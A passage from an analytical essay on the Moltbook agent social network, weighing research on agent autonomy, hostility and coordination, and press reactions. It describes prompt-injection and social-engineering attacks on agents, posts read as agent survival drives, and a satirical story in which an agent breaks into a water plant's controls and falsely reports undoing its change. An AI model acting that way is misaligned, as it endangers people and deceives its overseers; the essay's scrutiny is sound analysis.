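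In three-day windows, Li found very different shares of autonomous accounts: 9.2% around the viral weekend, 47.9% just after the restart and 39.3% in the last few days. Some of this variation may be real, since many owners were probably playing with their new agents during the viral weekend. But because the share varies so much, the overall figure of 15.3% is a poor measure of how many agents were running by themselves.

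The minimum number of posts matters too. The first version of the Li paper required only three posts per account and classified 26.5% of accounts as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. Li calculates that two effects of the longer period almost cancelled out, so the stricter minimum probably explains most of the change. Three posts give only two gaps, which can easily be similar by chance. With the formula used in the table above, two gaps can't produce a coefficient higher than 1, however uneven they are.

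### Where six viral themes came from

Li then searched the posts for keywords on six themes, found the earliest post on each, and looked at the timing of the account that wrote it. Li also compared how common each theme was before the shutdown and after the restart. Owners had to reconnect their agents, so Li expected themes that depended on owners' efforts to become rarer.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Share of posts, before and after | Size of the fall | Verdict |
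|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2%, then 4.0% | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51%, then 0.18% | 2.9-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | Not stated | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 0.43%, then 0.06% | 7.2-fold | Probably started by a person |
| "My human" | Too few posts to tell | 17.2%, then 4.4% | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |
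| Secret languages | Too few posts to tell | 0.75%, then 0.48% | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

Li's most striking finding is that none of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account, but this could easily have happened by chance. Li could classify the first account for only four themes, and only 15.3% of classifiable accounts counted as autonomous. Four classifiable accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time.

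In the summary of the extended version, Li also writes that four themes traced to accounts with irregular timing, but the results show this for only three. The exception is hostility to humans, the theme most relevant to the Skynet comparison. The first account to post about it had a coefficient of 0.881, which Li classes as "mixed". Li attributes the theme to people because it became much rarer after the restart.

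That fall is evidence, but its cause is hard to know. "My human", the phrase agents use for their owners, fell almost fourfold, and Li doesn't attribute this to absent owners. Moltbook's own instruction file had encouraged the phrase, and Li thinks the shutdown disrupted those suggestions. So a theme could become several times rarer for reasons other than owners no longer prompting it. The three themes with irregular first accounts fell by less than "my human" did. Hostility fell by more. Owners losing interest in a joke would explain that well, but so would a change in which accounts came back, since promotional posts rose from 20.1% to 28.0% after the restart while casual chat fell by more than half.

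Whatever the cause, the fall counts against the claim that agents shared hostile aims. If thousands of agents had wanted to overthrow people, the subject should have come up again once their owners reconnected them, but by Li's count it nearly vanished.

The keywords were crude, however. The hostility keywords included "humans are" and "obsolete", so they would have matched the post "The humans are screenshotting us", in which an agent denied hiding anything. The consciousness keywords included "existence". The first post to contain a keyword also may not have inspired the later ones, because models trained on similar text may reach the same subject independently.

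Li also treats sophisticated writing as a sign of a human author. The first consciousness post, on 28 January, discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which Li calls "unlikely to emerge from an untrained system". But the models behind these agents were highly trained, and they write essays like this on request. Li's similar argument about the absurd humour in the founding post of Crustafarianism is no stronger.

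Dominus, the agent that had written about whether it was really fascinated, apparently wrote that first consciousness post. Lewis found that on the same night Dominus posted a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one. A person could not type that fast, so software was posting for the account, which Li counts as irregular. The account's owner could still have told the agent to think about consciousness.

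### Checks on the timing method

Li originally reported other signs consistent with the timing evidence. Accounts with very uneven timing more often belonged to X users with no followers (28.5%, compared with 18.3% for the most regular accounts). They also scored higher for promotion and for text that seemed to complete an assigned task.

In the extended version, this agreement disappears. Neither the content of the posts nor the type of owner tracks the timing (Cramér's V is 0.04, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Li now argues that the signals measure different things. That may be true, but then the content and ownership data don't confirm that uneven timing comes from people. Li also had no posts of known origin on which to test the method.

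That leaves the shutdown as the main test, and Li gives conflicting accounts of who returned first. In one passage, Li says it was the human-influenced agents, because 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. In another, Li says agents on timers "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before the human operators did. It's also hard to see how agents on timers could have resumed without help, since Moltbook had reset every agent's API key.

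The 36.9% figure seems to be left over from the first version. The overall share in the extended version is 54.8%, which makes the contrast smaller. The 44-hour gap may also have distorted this test. Any account that returned after the shutdown had that gap in its record, and most accounts that posted in the first six hours were presumably returning ones. Unless Li corrected for the gap, it alone would have made many of them look irregular.

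Li acknowledges in a note in the paper that the work took less than three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools, and that "errors may remain".

### Authorship at scale

Li set out to improve on a more cautious report from the Network Contagion Research Institute, which had traced some hostile posts to human users. The institute examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days. According to Li, it judged the line between human and AI authorship "fundamentally ambiguous", because people could influence posts through several channels that the site could not block. Li objected that the institute had treated the difficulty "as a conclusion rather than a challenge to be solved".

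Given the problems with the timing method, the institute's conclusion that authorship is ambiguous has held up better. It is consistent with the tracing of particular posts, since an investigator can sometimes find the person behind one account without being able to sort 47,000 posts by authorship. If authorship is ambiguous, the posts alone support neither "no humans were involved" nor "it was all people".

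De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) studied Moltbook's first eight months in the October version of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, covering 4.2 million posts, 19.6 million comments and about 185,000 active accounts. They accept that nobody can fully verify how autonomous the agents were, but argue that the volume makes it implausible that people controlled each interaction.

Like Scott Alexander's argument from the speed of the comments, this is convincing for most of the site but not for the few posts that made headlines. De Marzo and colleagues found that spam bots had flooded 33,578 posts with repetitive comments, often in suspiciously round numbers such as 505 or 1,005. These posts were only 0.8% of the total but held about half of all the comments collected, and the researchers excluded them from their analysis.

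In the remaining data, De Marzo and colleagues found patterns familiar from human forums. A few posts attracted most of the discussion, and interest faded quickly, with a ten-hour-old post receiving comments at roughly a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post. They suggest that agents may show complex group behaviour like people's. But these patterns appear in so many systems that they can't show whether an agent chose its own subject or followed instructions.

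Moltbook's agents differed most clearly from people in how they voted. A post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but it got only about six times as many on Moltbook, where upvotes grew as the number of comments raised to the power 0.79. The team tested and ruled out four explanations, including hidden downvotes and the popularity of the post's author.

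Their count of downvotes is more useful for judging the manifesto. Only 0.31% of 13.5 million votes were downvotes. When almost every vote is an upvote, a high score shows that many accounts saw a post but is weak evidence that they agreed with it. David Krueger relied on the manifesto's upvotes in the Guardian, and this is another reason not to do so.

Weekly active accounts peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and then fell to less than a tenth of that. By October, few new agents were joining.

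Lewis comes closest to showing that particular agents were not people in disguise. The agent eudaemon_0, which campaigned for private messaging, made 6,224 comments in eleven days, nearly half of them within five seconds of the one before. Two long comments, of 704 and 763 characters, arrived less than a millisecond apart. Lewis writes that such signatures "rule out human puppeteering". A person could not have typed each comment, but could still have set the agent's mission and let it run. That is quite likely here, because eudaemon_0 wrote mostly about trust and security between agents, and its owner had it building a tool for that purpose.

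### How common hostility was

Several teams measured what the posts were about, which helps show whether agents shared hostile aims. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) collected 137,485 posts from 27,269 agents over nine days and found 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment. In slides on the same study, Zhang and colleagues count 646 anti-human posts (0.47% of the total), many of them satirical. That share is close to Li's 0.43% before the shutdown.

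According to the Washington Post story on Slashdot, the Network Contagion Research Institute found a "high number" of posts hostile to humans. This could be true even if only half a percent of posts were hostile, since half a percent of a very busy site is several hundred posts. A reporter looking for threats would have had plenty to quote, even though a reader scrolling at random would seldom have seen one.

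Another team, led by Lingyao Li of the University of South Florida, sorted posts by subject. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, had a computer group about 106,000 English-language posts from the first week into 150 clusters by their titles, then sorted the clusters into six themes by hand:

| Theme | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Consciousness and identity | 30.9% |
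| Building and repairing code | 22.0% |
| Tokens and trading | 18.0% |
| Greetings and community rituals | 15.7% |
| Security threats | 8.0% |
| Helping people | 5.4% |

Hostility wasn't common enough to form a separate theme, though some hostile posts may have been grouped under other themes. A separate emotion classifier found anger in 1.59% of posts and no particular emotion in about 80%. It classified only tone, so it could have labelled a calmly worded threat as neutral.

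The same study comes closest, in this research, to supporting the Skynet comparison. One agent wrote that it wanted to be the first to pay its own server bills, and others worked on ways to keep their memory. Li and colleagues read such posts as signs of "instrumental survival drives" and connect them to instrumental convergence, the theory that systems with very different goals will tend to seek survival and resources because these help with almost any goal.

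That goes well beyond the evidence. A post about paying for a server doesn't show that the agent has paid for one, and an owner who wants a reliable assistant has good reason to ask it to fix its memory. The researchers also treated every post as the work of an autonomous agent, though they concede near the end that this may overstate the agents' autonomy if people influenced much of the activity. They are more careful about consciousness, and say that talking about it doesn't prove an agent has it.

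### Whether agents worked together

Agents would need some back-and-forth to form a shared plan, and there was very little. Li and colleagues counted 19,580 replies to 496,921 comments, or about one reply for every 25. De Marzo and colleagues found that even in discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically only three deep. As more agents answered the original post, these chains hardly got longer.

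The studies also measured reciprocity, the share of links between accounts that run in both directions. Ning Li found 1.09%, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. Zhang and colleagues found 4.1%, as Lewis reports, and Lingyao Li and colleagues found 12.9%. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Ning Li had only 11.6% of the comments and counted only comments on an account's posts, so many returned comments would have been missing. Lingyao Li's team also counted replies to comments. Even the highest figure suggests that most agents were addressing whichever accounts they happened to encounter.

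*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examines whether agents became more alike as they interacted, and finds that they barely changed. Feedback such as votes had little effect on what they wrote, and no agent or text became a lasting point of reference for the others. This is strong evidence against a movement with leaders and a common programme, at least a public one.

Lewis points out that an idea can spread without much conversation. AI-Noon, evidently the agent that reminded its owner's family to pray, wrote about *isnad*, the Islamic practice of checking a saying by examining everyone who passed it on. eudaemon_0 applied the term to checking who had written and inspected a piece of software. eudaemon_0 replied to AI-Noon only eight times, yet the word later appeared in 4,618 posts and comments by other accounts, most of which credited neither agent.

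So agents could pick up a common idea, and a low reciprocity figure would not show it. But 4,618 is only about 0.2% of the posts and comments in Lewis's data, and the idea was a security measure. An owner or a spammer could also have spread the term, since Lewis counted where it appeared but did not establish why.

A few accounts could also produce many of the comments. Li found four accounts that made 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical delay was 12 seconds. Li thinks a single operator ran them, but admits that their comments were more varied than usual, which doesn't fit that explanation very well. Their comments made up 32% of those in the first version of the study, but only about 3% of the 3.86 million Li later reported for the whole site.

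*When Agents Talk* (2026) likewise documents coordinated campaigns that could produce thousands of posts in minutes.

### Secret languages and attacks

The studies provide less evidence about whether agents hid from people. Posts that matched Li's keywords for secret languages were rare, and they became only a little rarer after the restart. None of the research identifies a code that agents used and people couldn't read. Lewis describes an agent that invented the pronoun "rek~mi", for an "I" put together from a summary of an earlier self, but the word was hardly secret, since Lewis could quote its definition. Researchers have since begun to study such proposed languages. Public posts don't show what agents sent each other privately, so these datasets can't rule out a hidden channel.

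The findings on the means to do harm are more worrying. *When Agents Talk* classifies 18.28% of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, a broad category that includes more than attacks. The researchers identified 74 kinds of malicious behaviour, including attempts to collect passwords or get agents to install untrusted skills, and instructions to run commands on the owner's computer. These often appeared in ordinary discussions of how agents work, where an agent looking for technical help would be likely to read them.

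Social engineering, which means talking the target into something, made up 31.9% of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues recorded, and prompt injection only 3.7%. They found that adversarial posts received six times as much engagement as normal ones.

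## The fictional "leaked" account and other satire

The most frightening account of what Moltbook's agents did is a short story, *LEAKED*, from the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. In it, agents cause a gas leak at a water treatment plant in Stockton, California, that kills two people and sends dozens to hospital. No such disaster happened, though researchers did find plenty of scams on Moltbook.

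The story has no byline, and an opening notice presents it as an anonymous document from a Moltbook forum. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter, is almost certainly the author. The story is set on 30 and 31 January, and *Weekly Top Picks #112* (Romero, 2026) listed it among the newsletter's recent posts on 3 February, so it came out between 31 January and 3 February. Romero kept up the pretence in that list, adding "Authorship unknown. Discretion advised."

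### The plot

The narrator is an agent who claims to be betraying its kind by telling people what happened. An agent called Seraphine_7 asks the others for help getting into the plant's computers, supposedly for research, and about two dozen respond. Another agent publishes a long essay that cites 1,700 academic papers, only three of which exist. The narrator remarks that the discussion looked a lot like a thread on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk.

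Meanwhile, hundreds of agents start ending their posts with "See you tomorrow in the Moltbook". During the night one agent gets into the plant's controls, and another changes a setting to prove that it can. It reports that it has put everything back, but it hasn't, and the narrator can't say whether that was deliberate. An alarm brings in the plant's manager, Dwayne Kowalczyk, but an instrument wrongly shows that all is well, so he goes home, and the gas escapes. His employers put him on leave, and nobody mentions Moltbook.

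The tone changes when the narrator says "Ooooookay" and announces that the plant and the posts were a cover-up and that "The vector of attack is this document". In the story, readers let it onto their devices by opening it, and it has turned their chatbots against them. The chatbots resent people for insulting them and treating them as slaves. The narrator then speaks "directly to you", apparently meaning the reader's chatbot, and signs off with the phrase the agents had been repeating.

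### How the story imitates a leak

Nearly everything in the story has an exact time, and some of the times are carefully worked out. Seraphine_7 posts at 4:47 PM in California, and Peter Steinberger hears about it and closes his laptop at 2:30 AM in Vienna, which is 43 minutes later after allowing for the time difference. The Stockton Record reports 43 people in hospital by 10 AM, and the Sacramento Bee reports 45 half an hour later. The governor declares an emergency, and three federal agencies open investigations.

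The account mixes real people and remarks with invented agents. Karpathy's comment about a "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" is genuine, as is the figure of 150,000 agents from his longer post. The narrator also discusses Scott Alexander's first blog post about the site. A reader who checked any of these details would have found it was real, which might have made the rest more believable.

The narrator promises "receipts", including screenshots, and says that anyone can verify them as long as the posts stay up. But by the end of the story Steinberger has taken the site down, so nobody can check. Moltbook happened to go offline in early February, so anyone who looked for the posts during the outage would have found the site down, as the story described.

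The chronology reveals that the story is fictional, though. The narrator says it compiled the document at about 3 AM, before the gas escaped, and posted it on Moltbook at noon. By the narrator's own account, Steinberger had already announced the shutdown by then. These inconsistencies may be deliberate clues or slips.

The story also wrongly calls Steinberger "the visionary hacker behind Moltbook". He made OpenClaw. Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, as *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in Fortune on 2 February. The mistake was common. In *Roundup #34*, the newsletter writer gijs complained that many people online were blaming OpenClaw's developer for Moltbook's problems.

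Romero may have made the mistake on purpose, to imitate careless posts, but nothing in the text marks it as a joke. It is also unfair to Steinberger, who didn't run the site. The story has him brush off a warning hours before two people die and gives a supposed street address for him.

### Parody or warning

The ending reads as a parody of people who believe screenshots. The narrator jeers at readers who thought they were getting a scoop and read on despite the warning at the top. The warning said nobody could be sure whether the events were real or fictional, and it mentioned a "moderate infohazard risk" (an infohazard is information that can do harm when people learn it). Both statements would tempt a curious person to keep reading. The narrator even asks itself why it is revealing its plans, as film villains tend to do.

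The first part is harder to read as a joke about gullible readers, because most of the blame falls on careless people. When someone shows Steinberger the exchange about the plant, he answers, "Guys, guys. They're just chatting." The plant's safety system runs on software that its maker no longer supports. Kowalczyk has asked for upgrades three times and got nothing, because the money went to data centres and nuclear power. Seraphine_7's questions are suspicious, but the accident requires only an agent that shows off and then wrongly reports that it has cleaned up after itself.

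One line near the end also supports reading the story as a warning: "You will always normalize deviance until it hits you in the face." Normalising deviance means breaking a safety rule, getting away with it, and coming to treat the risk as normal. People often use the idea to explain the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which Simon Willison also brought up in connection with Moltbook.

The line fits the parody because the narrator is taunting people for ignoring a notice. But reading an alarming article isn't breaking a safety rule and getting away with it. An owner comes much closer to that by giving an agent their passwords, seeing nothing go wrong and then giving it more access.

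The twist, in which a document turns a chatbot against its user, exaggerates a real kind of attack called prompt injection. The story contains no hidden instructions that would work, and opening a web page doesn't by itself give its author control of the reader's chatbot.

The main objection to reading the story as a warning is that the narrator describes a disaster that grew out of negligence, then takes it back and replaces it with a more familiar robot revolt. This would be an odd ending if Romero's only aim were to warn about neglected water plants. The story is most likely both a parody aimed at readers and a warning to people who build and connect these systems.

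Romero's next digest, *Weekly Top Picks #113*, is consistent with this. Romero (2026) wrote there on 9 February that "Moltbook was fake (of course)" and called its collapse predictable, but someone can think the agents' plots were fake and still think the software was dangerous.

### Jokes, costumes and comic columns

Most of the satire was much shorter and appeared almost as soon as the site went viral. The most popular example in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, is a three-line dialogue. A programmer tells a language model to pretend to be alive, the model answers "I am alive", and the programmer says, "What have I done". An X user reposted it on 31 January as the "Moltbook debate in a nutshell", and the repost got more than 61,000 likes in two days. The original dates from 19 December 2025, nearly six weeks before Moltbook opened, so the joke was about language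 models in general.

The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* includes another version, a comic in which somebody tells a computer to say "I am alive" and then reacts with "oh my god". The joke is fair in that we learn little about a model from frightening words somebody asked it to write. It fits the user who had a bot post a plan to "overthrow humanity" very well, but it fits an agent that picked up a subject from its everyday work much less well.

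Another joke was about people sneaking onto Moltbook. On 30 January an X user posted a picture captioned "Trying to join Moltbook as a human", and the post drew over 19,000 likes in three days. The picture shows somebody dressed as a red lobster, according to Making Science Public's *Snapshots of a metaphorical firework*, a 13 February blog survey of reactions. The blogger yogesh reposted it in *Moltbook Is Mid* and asked whether agents would notice a person who signed up undercover. Nobody seemed to notice Tenable's researcher, who tried this.

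Satirists also mocked the agents' habits. Making Science Public describes a "Cringe Bingo Card" on LessWrong that listed typical agent remarks with a put-down for each. "Just hatched!" got the reply "You are not a chicken. You were instantiated". An agent wondering whether it was conscious was told it was only posting at 3am "like every other creature with anxiety". The joke relied on agents repeating themselves, and Lingyao Li's team found that nearly a third of posts were about consciousness and identity.

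Professional writers also mocked Moltbook. On the games site Kotaku, John Walker wrote that it was about as threatening as "a bunch of Speak & Spells in an echoey parking lot", referring to a talking spelling toy from 1978. Gazetteer SF's *Manic Monday*, a comic column about the tech industry, suggested that the lobster theme might come from carcinisation, the tendency of some animals to evolve into crabs. It compared the posts to those of "the most annoying humans you mute on other platforms".

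The column also wrongly states that "Humans cannot post on Moltbook". That was the site's rule, but humans could post anyway. The column makes this error even though it mocks people who saw the singularity in Moltbook and asks how anyone could know that a fleet of prompted agents wasn't behind it all.

### Whether the satire misled anyone

No reader is on record as believing the Stockton disaster story. It would have been easy to check, because every Californian newspaper would have reported two deaths and a state of emergency. Making Science Public collected parodies and references to science fiction without mentioning the story, which suggests that it didn't spread widely. This doesn't prove that nobody believed it. Romero labelled another invented piece "fictionalized, I wrote it myself!" in the digest of 9 February, but the Moltbook story had no such label in the digest of 3 February.

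The joke most likely to have fooled people was the supposed test that required 10,000 clicks in under a second. Know Your Meme traces it to an X user's post of 30 January, which got over 12,000 likes in three days, though the likes don't show how many people believed it. Know Your Meme calls the post a meme and Making Science Public calls it a "viral fake post". Both can be right, because a joke can lose its context as people share it. Moltbook introduced its real test, the maths puzzle, about two weeks after the post.

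The clearest case of a joke being treated as evidence for alarm came from an agent's account, not from a satirist. The agent complained that it had turned a 47-page PDF into what it called a beautiful synthesis, only for its owner to ask, "can you make it shorter". It replied that it was deleting its memory files. The screenshot that spread on X shows that the post came from "m/shitposts", a forum named after a word for deliberately silly posts. This is evidently the complaint that the Hindustan Times listed among its reasons to think of Skynet.

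The satirical newspaper The Onion also covered Moltbook. According to an apparently automated summary on the website Feedbagel, the article presents Moltbook through absurd headlines that seem to come from the agents or to be about them. One of the summary's examples, "Mailman Strongly Hinting He Wants To Be Chased", is much more likely to be an ordinary Onion headline from elsewhere on the page, so the summary probably misinterprets the joke.

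Some of the news was also hard to tell from comedy. On 3 February the British newspaper Metro put Moltbook on its front page under "Computer says no, no, no!", a play on a catchphrase from a television comedy. The front page described bots moaning that people used them as slaves, and the online headline said they were plotting "total human extinction". Readers expect a newspaper to report real events, so Metro's coverage was probably more likely to mislead them than an anonymous document that ends with the narrator laughing at them.

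### What fiction can add to the dispute

*LEAKED* shows how agents can be dangerous even when they are only playing a part. Many sceptics thought Moltbook was harmless because its agents were only playing a part. The narrator cites Janus, a pseudonymous writer whose 2022 essay *Simulators* presented language models as systems that can imitate any character, whatever that character wants. A model could play a terrorist as easily as a helpful assistant. If it has access to real machinery in that role, people can get hurt even though the model has no lasting goal of hurting them.

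Alexander makes a similar point in his second post about Moltbook, where he is plainly tired of hearing the agents compared to a tape recorder repeating "I AM ALIVE". An AI that produces a working program while pretending to write one has written a program. By the same reasoning, an agent that pretends to be a burglar and gets into somebody's computer has broken in.

A story can show that this is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Romero decided that the agents would get into the plant, that one of them would fail to undo its change, and that the manager would trust a faulty reading. If any of these had gone differently, nobody would have died. Judging the danger would require examining real water plants and testing what real agents can do to them.

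The story also cannot be evidence about whether Moltbook's agents were hostile, since Seraphine_7 does only what the author has it do. Ethan Mollick attributed the tone of many Moltbook posts to the models having learned from science fiction about AI. A future agent that posts about attacking a water plant may therefore be imitating a story like this one.

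## Criticism of the coverage and replies to it

Some commentators were more interested in why so many people had been ready to believe the posts than in who had written them. Kahn (2026) pointed out on 3 February that the press had told nearly the same story nine years earlier, about two chatbots with a secret language (*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*).

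### The Facebook bots of 2017

Researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech wanted a chatbot that could negotiate with a person. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had two agents divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own secret point values for the objects, which added up to 10 for the whole pool. With one book, two hats and three balls, for example, one agent might get 4 points for the book, 3 for each hat and nothing for the balls, while the other gets 1 for the book, nothing for the hats and 3 for each ball. They should give the balls to the second agent and the rest to the first, but they have to find that out by talking. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

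The team first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, which made it fluent but too willing to compromise. They then had it practise against another bot and rewarded it for the points it won. This method, reinforcement learning, makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward depended only on the deal, so if both bots are learning, they can drift away from English into any wording that gets the right response from the other.

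Lewis and colleagues found that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". They prevented this by letting only one agent learn while the other continued to imitate people. They also regularly gave the learner more training on the human negotiations.

A few garbled lines became famous, such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The fact-checking site Snopes quotes one of the researchers, Dhruv Batra, explaining that the bots may have repeated words to express quantity, so that saying a word five times meant wanting five of something. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) dismissed the lines as nonsense from "a pair of dumb bots". Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes that "in some sense, they had a simple language", which was neither important nor particularly surprising.

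Facebook had described the work in a rather dry blog post on 14 June, and a magazine report a month later wasn't alarmist either. By the end of July, the Telegraph had announced that Facebook "shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and the Sun had asked whether machines were taking over. Snopes links the change of tone to Elon Musk, whose warning about AI to US state governors on 15 July reminded some people of Skynet.

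On 31 July Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible", according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017). The team had changed the training because a bot that talks in code is no use for negotiating with people, and nobody had shut it down out of fear.

### Why Kahn thought the two cases differed

Batra, who now runs a start-up that builds AI agents, told Kahn that Moltbook felt like "that same movie" playing again. He said people want to find intention in things that have "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations". He also said the models behind Moltbook's agents had no doubt been trained on coverage of his experiment, so a bot that proposes a secret language may be repeating a newspaper scare about bots with a secret language.

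Kahn agrees about the press but thinks the Moltbook bots' behavior had a different cause. The 2017 bots changed how they wrote because the change earned them points. Moltbook's models had finished their training, so nothing they posted could alter them, and they had learned mostly from text written by people. Kahn argues that when one of them asks for a private channel, it is writing what a bot would plausibly write on a Reddit for bots. Its training text included a great deal of science fiction and many posts by Reddit users asking to continue in private messages.

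The contrast is starker than Kahn suggests. The bots in 2017 did drift away from English but never mentioned a secret language, while the agents in 2026 discussed secret languages in readable English. The 2017 newspapers therefore had a better factual basis for a story about bots with their own language, although they were wrong about the panic and the shutdown.

Kahn, however, overstates one premise, that language models learn "only a tiny bit" through reinforcement learning. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, written three weeks before Moltbook went viral, Willison (2026) describes reinforcement learning on programming tasks as the key change of 2025 and says the major labs competed at it all year. He names Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind many Moltbook agents, among the results. This gives little support to the alarming reading of the posts, because training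 on code rewards working programs, not private chats with other bots. But it does mean that mimicry doesn't fully describe what these models do once someone gives them a task.

An agent's behaviour can also change after training, since the agent keeps notes in files and reads what others write. Kahn partly acknowledges this, noting that one post about robot consciousness can prompt every bot that reads it to write more.

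Kahn's article also makes a mistake of the kind it criticizes. Its first example of a breathless headline is "A social network for AI threatens a 'total purge' of humanity", which Kahn attributes to "one normally sober science website". The site is Live Science, and its headline continues "but some experts say it's a hoax". Live Science didn't add the doubts in response to Kahn, because a copy from 2 February, the day before Kahn's article, already has the full headline. Live Science also wrote in the subheading that the real dangers lay elsewhere. Somebody who knew the coverage only from Kahn would think Live Science more credulous than it was, but Kahn's argument doesn't depend on this example, since several other headlines were worse.

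### Whether the alarm was marketing

Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026) see Moltbook as a sales pitch in *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype*. Emily Bender is a linguist and a long-standing critic of claims about machine intelligence. Like Ethan Mollick, the three find it unsurprising that models trained partly on Reddit write like Reddit users. They call the result "at best interactive fiction" and describe the excitement as either a collective enchantment or "a cynical boosting of the technology to create more hype".

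ArtReview's essay *AI Is Nothing Without Its Theatre* argues that Moltbook's real achievement was rhetorical, because hints of science fiction let the industry talk as if its products already worked. It says the industry prefers to boast about intelligence and sentience because these are easy to mimic and hard to verify. Futurism adds a commercial motive, since companies including Microsoft were having trouble selling agents and Moltbook was "an exciting shot in the arm".

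This criticism also predates Moltbook. In 2017 Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, told The Register that corporate labs were partly to blame for overheated AI news, because they promoted their work in a way that most natural scientists would once have found unbecoming.

Some people did stand to gain from the attention, including holders of the MOLT token, sellers of messaging apps, and Schlicht, who sold the site to Meta within six weeks. It is much harder to show that the industry wanted people to be frightened. Sam Altman said Moltbook might be a fad. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, called it "a mirage", even though Futurism had named Microsoft as the company struggling to sell agents. PauseAI called the site a milestone, but it wants governments to halt AI development. The loudest complaint about the 2017 scare came from one of Facebook's own researchers. Marketing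 explains the enthusiasm of people like Musk better than it explains headlines about extinction, which newspapers have their own reasons to print.

ArtReview also gets several facts wrong, mostly in ways that suit its case. It calls OpenClaw the company behind Moltbook. It says the site's failures had "yet to register" on Andrej Karpathy's X feed, but Karpathy had called the site a dumpster fire there on the day of his first post. It says Altman hired Peter Steinberger because he was impressed with Moltbook, but Altman had praised OpenClaw. It also treats the finding of 17,000 owners as confirmation that "nothing happens on Moltbook that hasn't already been prompted", but a count of owners can't show whether the activity was prompted.

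The essay also draws on Bogna Konior, a scholar of technology, who holds that true intelligence conceals itself. By that standard, an agent that uses a public forum to announce its plan for a private channel is not very intelligent. Such an announcement does count against a competent conspiracy. But reading a forum can't test the theory that clever machines keep quiet, because silence would also fit it.

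*Welcome to Moltbook*, a collection of reactions on the forum LessWrong, also includes a reply about the blandness of the posts. A commenter called Roko says Moltbook is "basically proof" that AIs can have independent agency while they are still "bland midwits". "Proof" is far too strong, since Roko didn't know what the owners had asked for. But the underlying point is sound. Muldowney and colleagues show that the text is unoriginal, and an agent can write unoriginal text and still act without anyone approving each step.

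### Whether people were reading minds into text

Other critics thought the episode was mainly about human psychology. Quartz (2026) wrote that the panic "says more about us than it does about the machines". People have told stories about rebellious robots since Isaac Asimov's in the 1940s. The models learned from those stories, and Quartz described the agents as "completing a pattern we spent 75 years laying down for them". Readers recognised the pattern at once because they had grown up on the same stories.

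Quartz also cites the Wired reporter who went undercover on the site. The reporter's most engaged responses came from an earnest post about an AI's fear of death. Quartz takes this as a reason to wonder how much of the viral content came from bots. It is better evidence that one person could easily start such a conversation, whether people or bots replied.

Suleyman made a similar case in early February, writing on LinkedIn that the posts were "a performance, a mirage", according to Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has one word*. In an essay of 18 March, *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, Suleyman (2026) argues that a model trained to predict human text learns to sound like someone with an inner life, because people usually write "I decided" and seldom "the path chosen was". He adds that evolution has made people quick to see agency everywhere. Together, these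 lead readers to find a mind in the output, which he calls "seemingly conscious AI".

He then says that developers "deliberately engineer" this appearance through emotional language, long-term memory and personalities designed to win trust. That fits awkwardly with the first explanation, in which the "I" comes from ordinary human writing. Both could be true, but they call for different remedies. A developer can drop a flirtatious personality fairly easily, but removing the first person from a model trained on human text would be much harder. On Moltbook, much of the personality came from a third source, the owners, who wrote it into their agents' files.

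The habit is much older than language models. *If software is narrative*, a scholarly article that opens with the 2017 Facebook scare, is about ELIZA, a simple chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. Competing stories about the program went well beyond what it did.

Some replies criticized Suleyman himself. In May, the University of Technology Sydney published a column (UTS, 2026) noting that he had warned against overhyping AI only ten days before the Financial Times aired an interview in which he made a bold prediction of his own. The criticism is fair, but it has no bearing on whether he was right about Moltbook.

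A better reply is that explaining why people believe something doesn't settle whether it is true. People would be inclined to see plotting agents whether or not any were plotting, so the inclination shows only that a reader's first impression is weak evidence. To show that the agents weren't plotting, the critics need facts about them, such as how their models were trained and what their owners had told them.

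Suleyman and Quartz also focus mostly on consciousness, but the Skynet comparison does not depend on it. A program that deletes a hospital's records does the same damage whether or not it is conscious. Suleyman seems to accept this, since he wants agents to stay accountable to people as their autonomy grows.

The psychological point also applies to the sceptics, since critics of marketing found marketing in Moltbook and security researchers found a security hole. Astral Codex Ten had described the site in its first days as "a perfectly bent mirror where everyone can see what they want". Platformer sensibly concluded that no single reading would be enough.

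### Whether the spectacle hid the security problem

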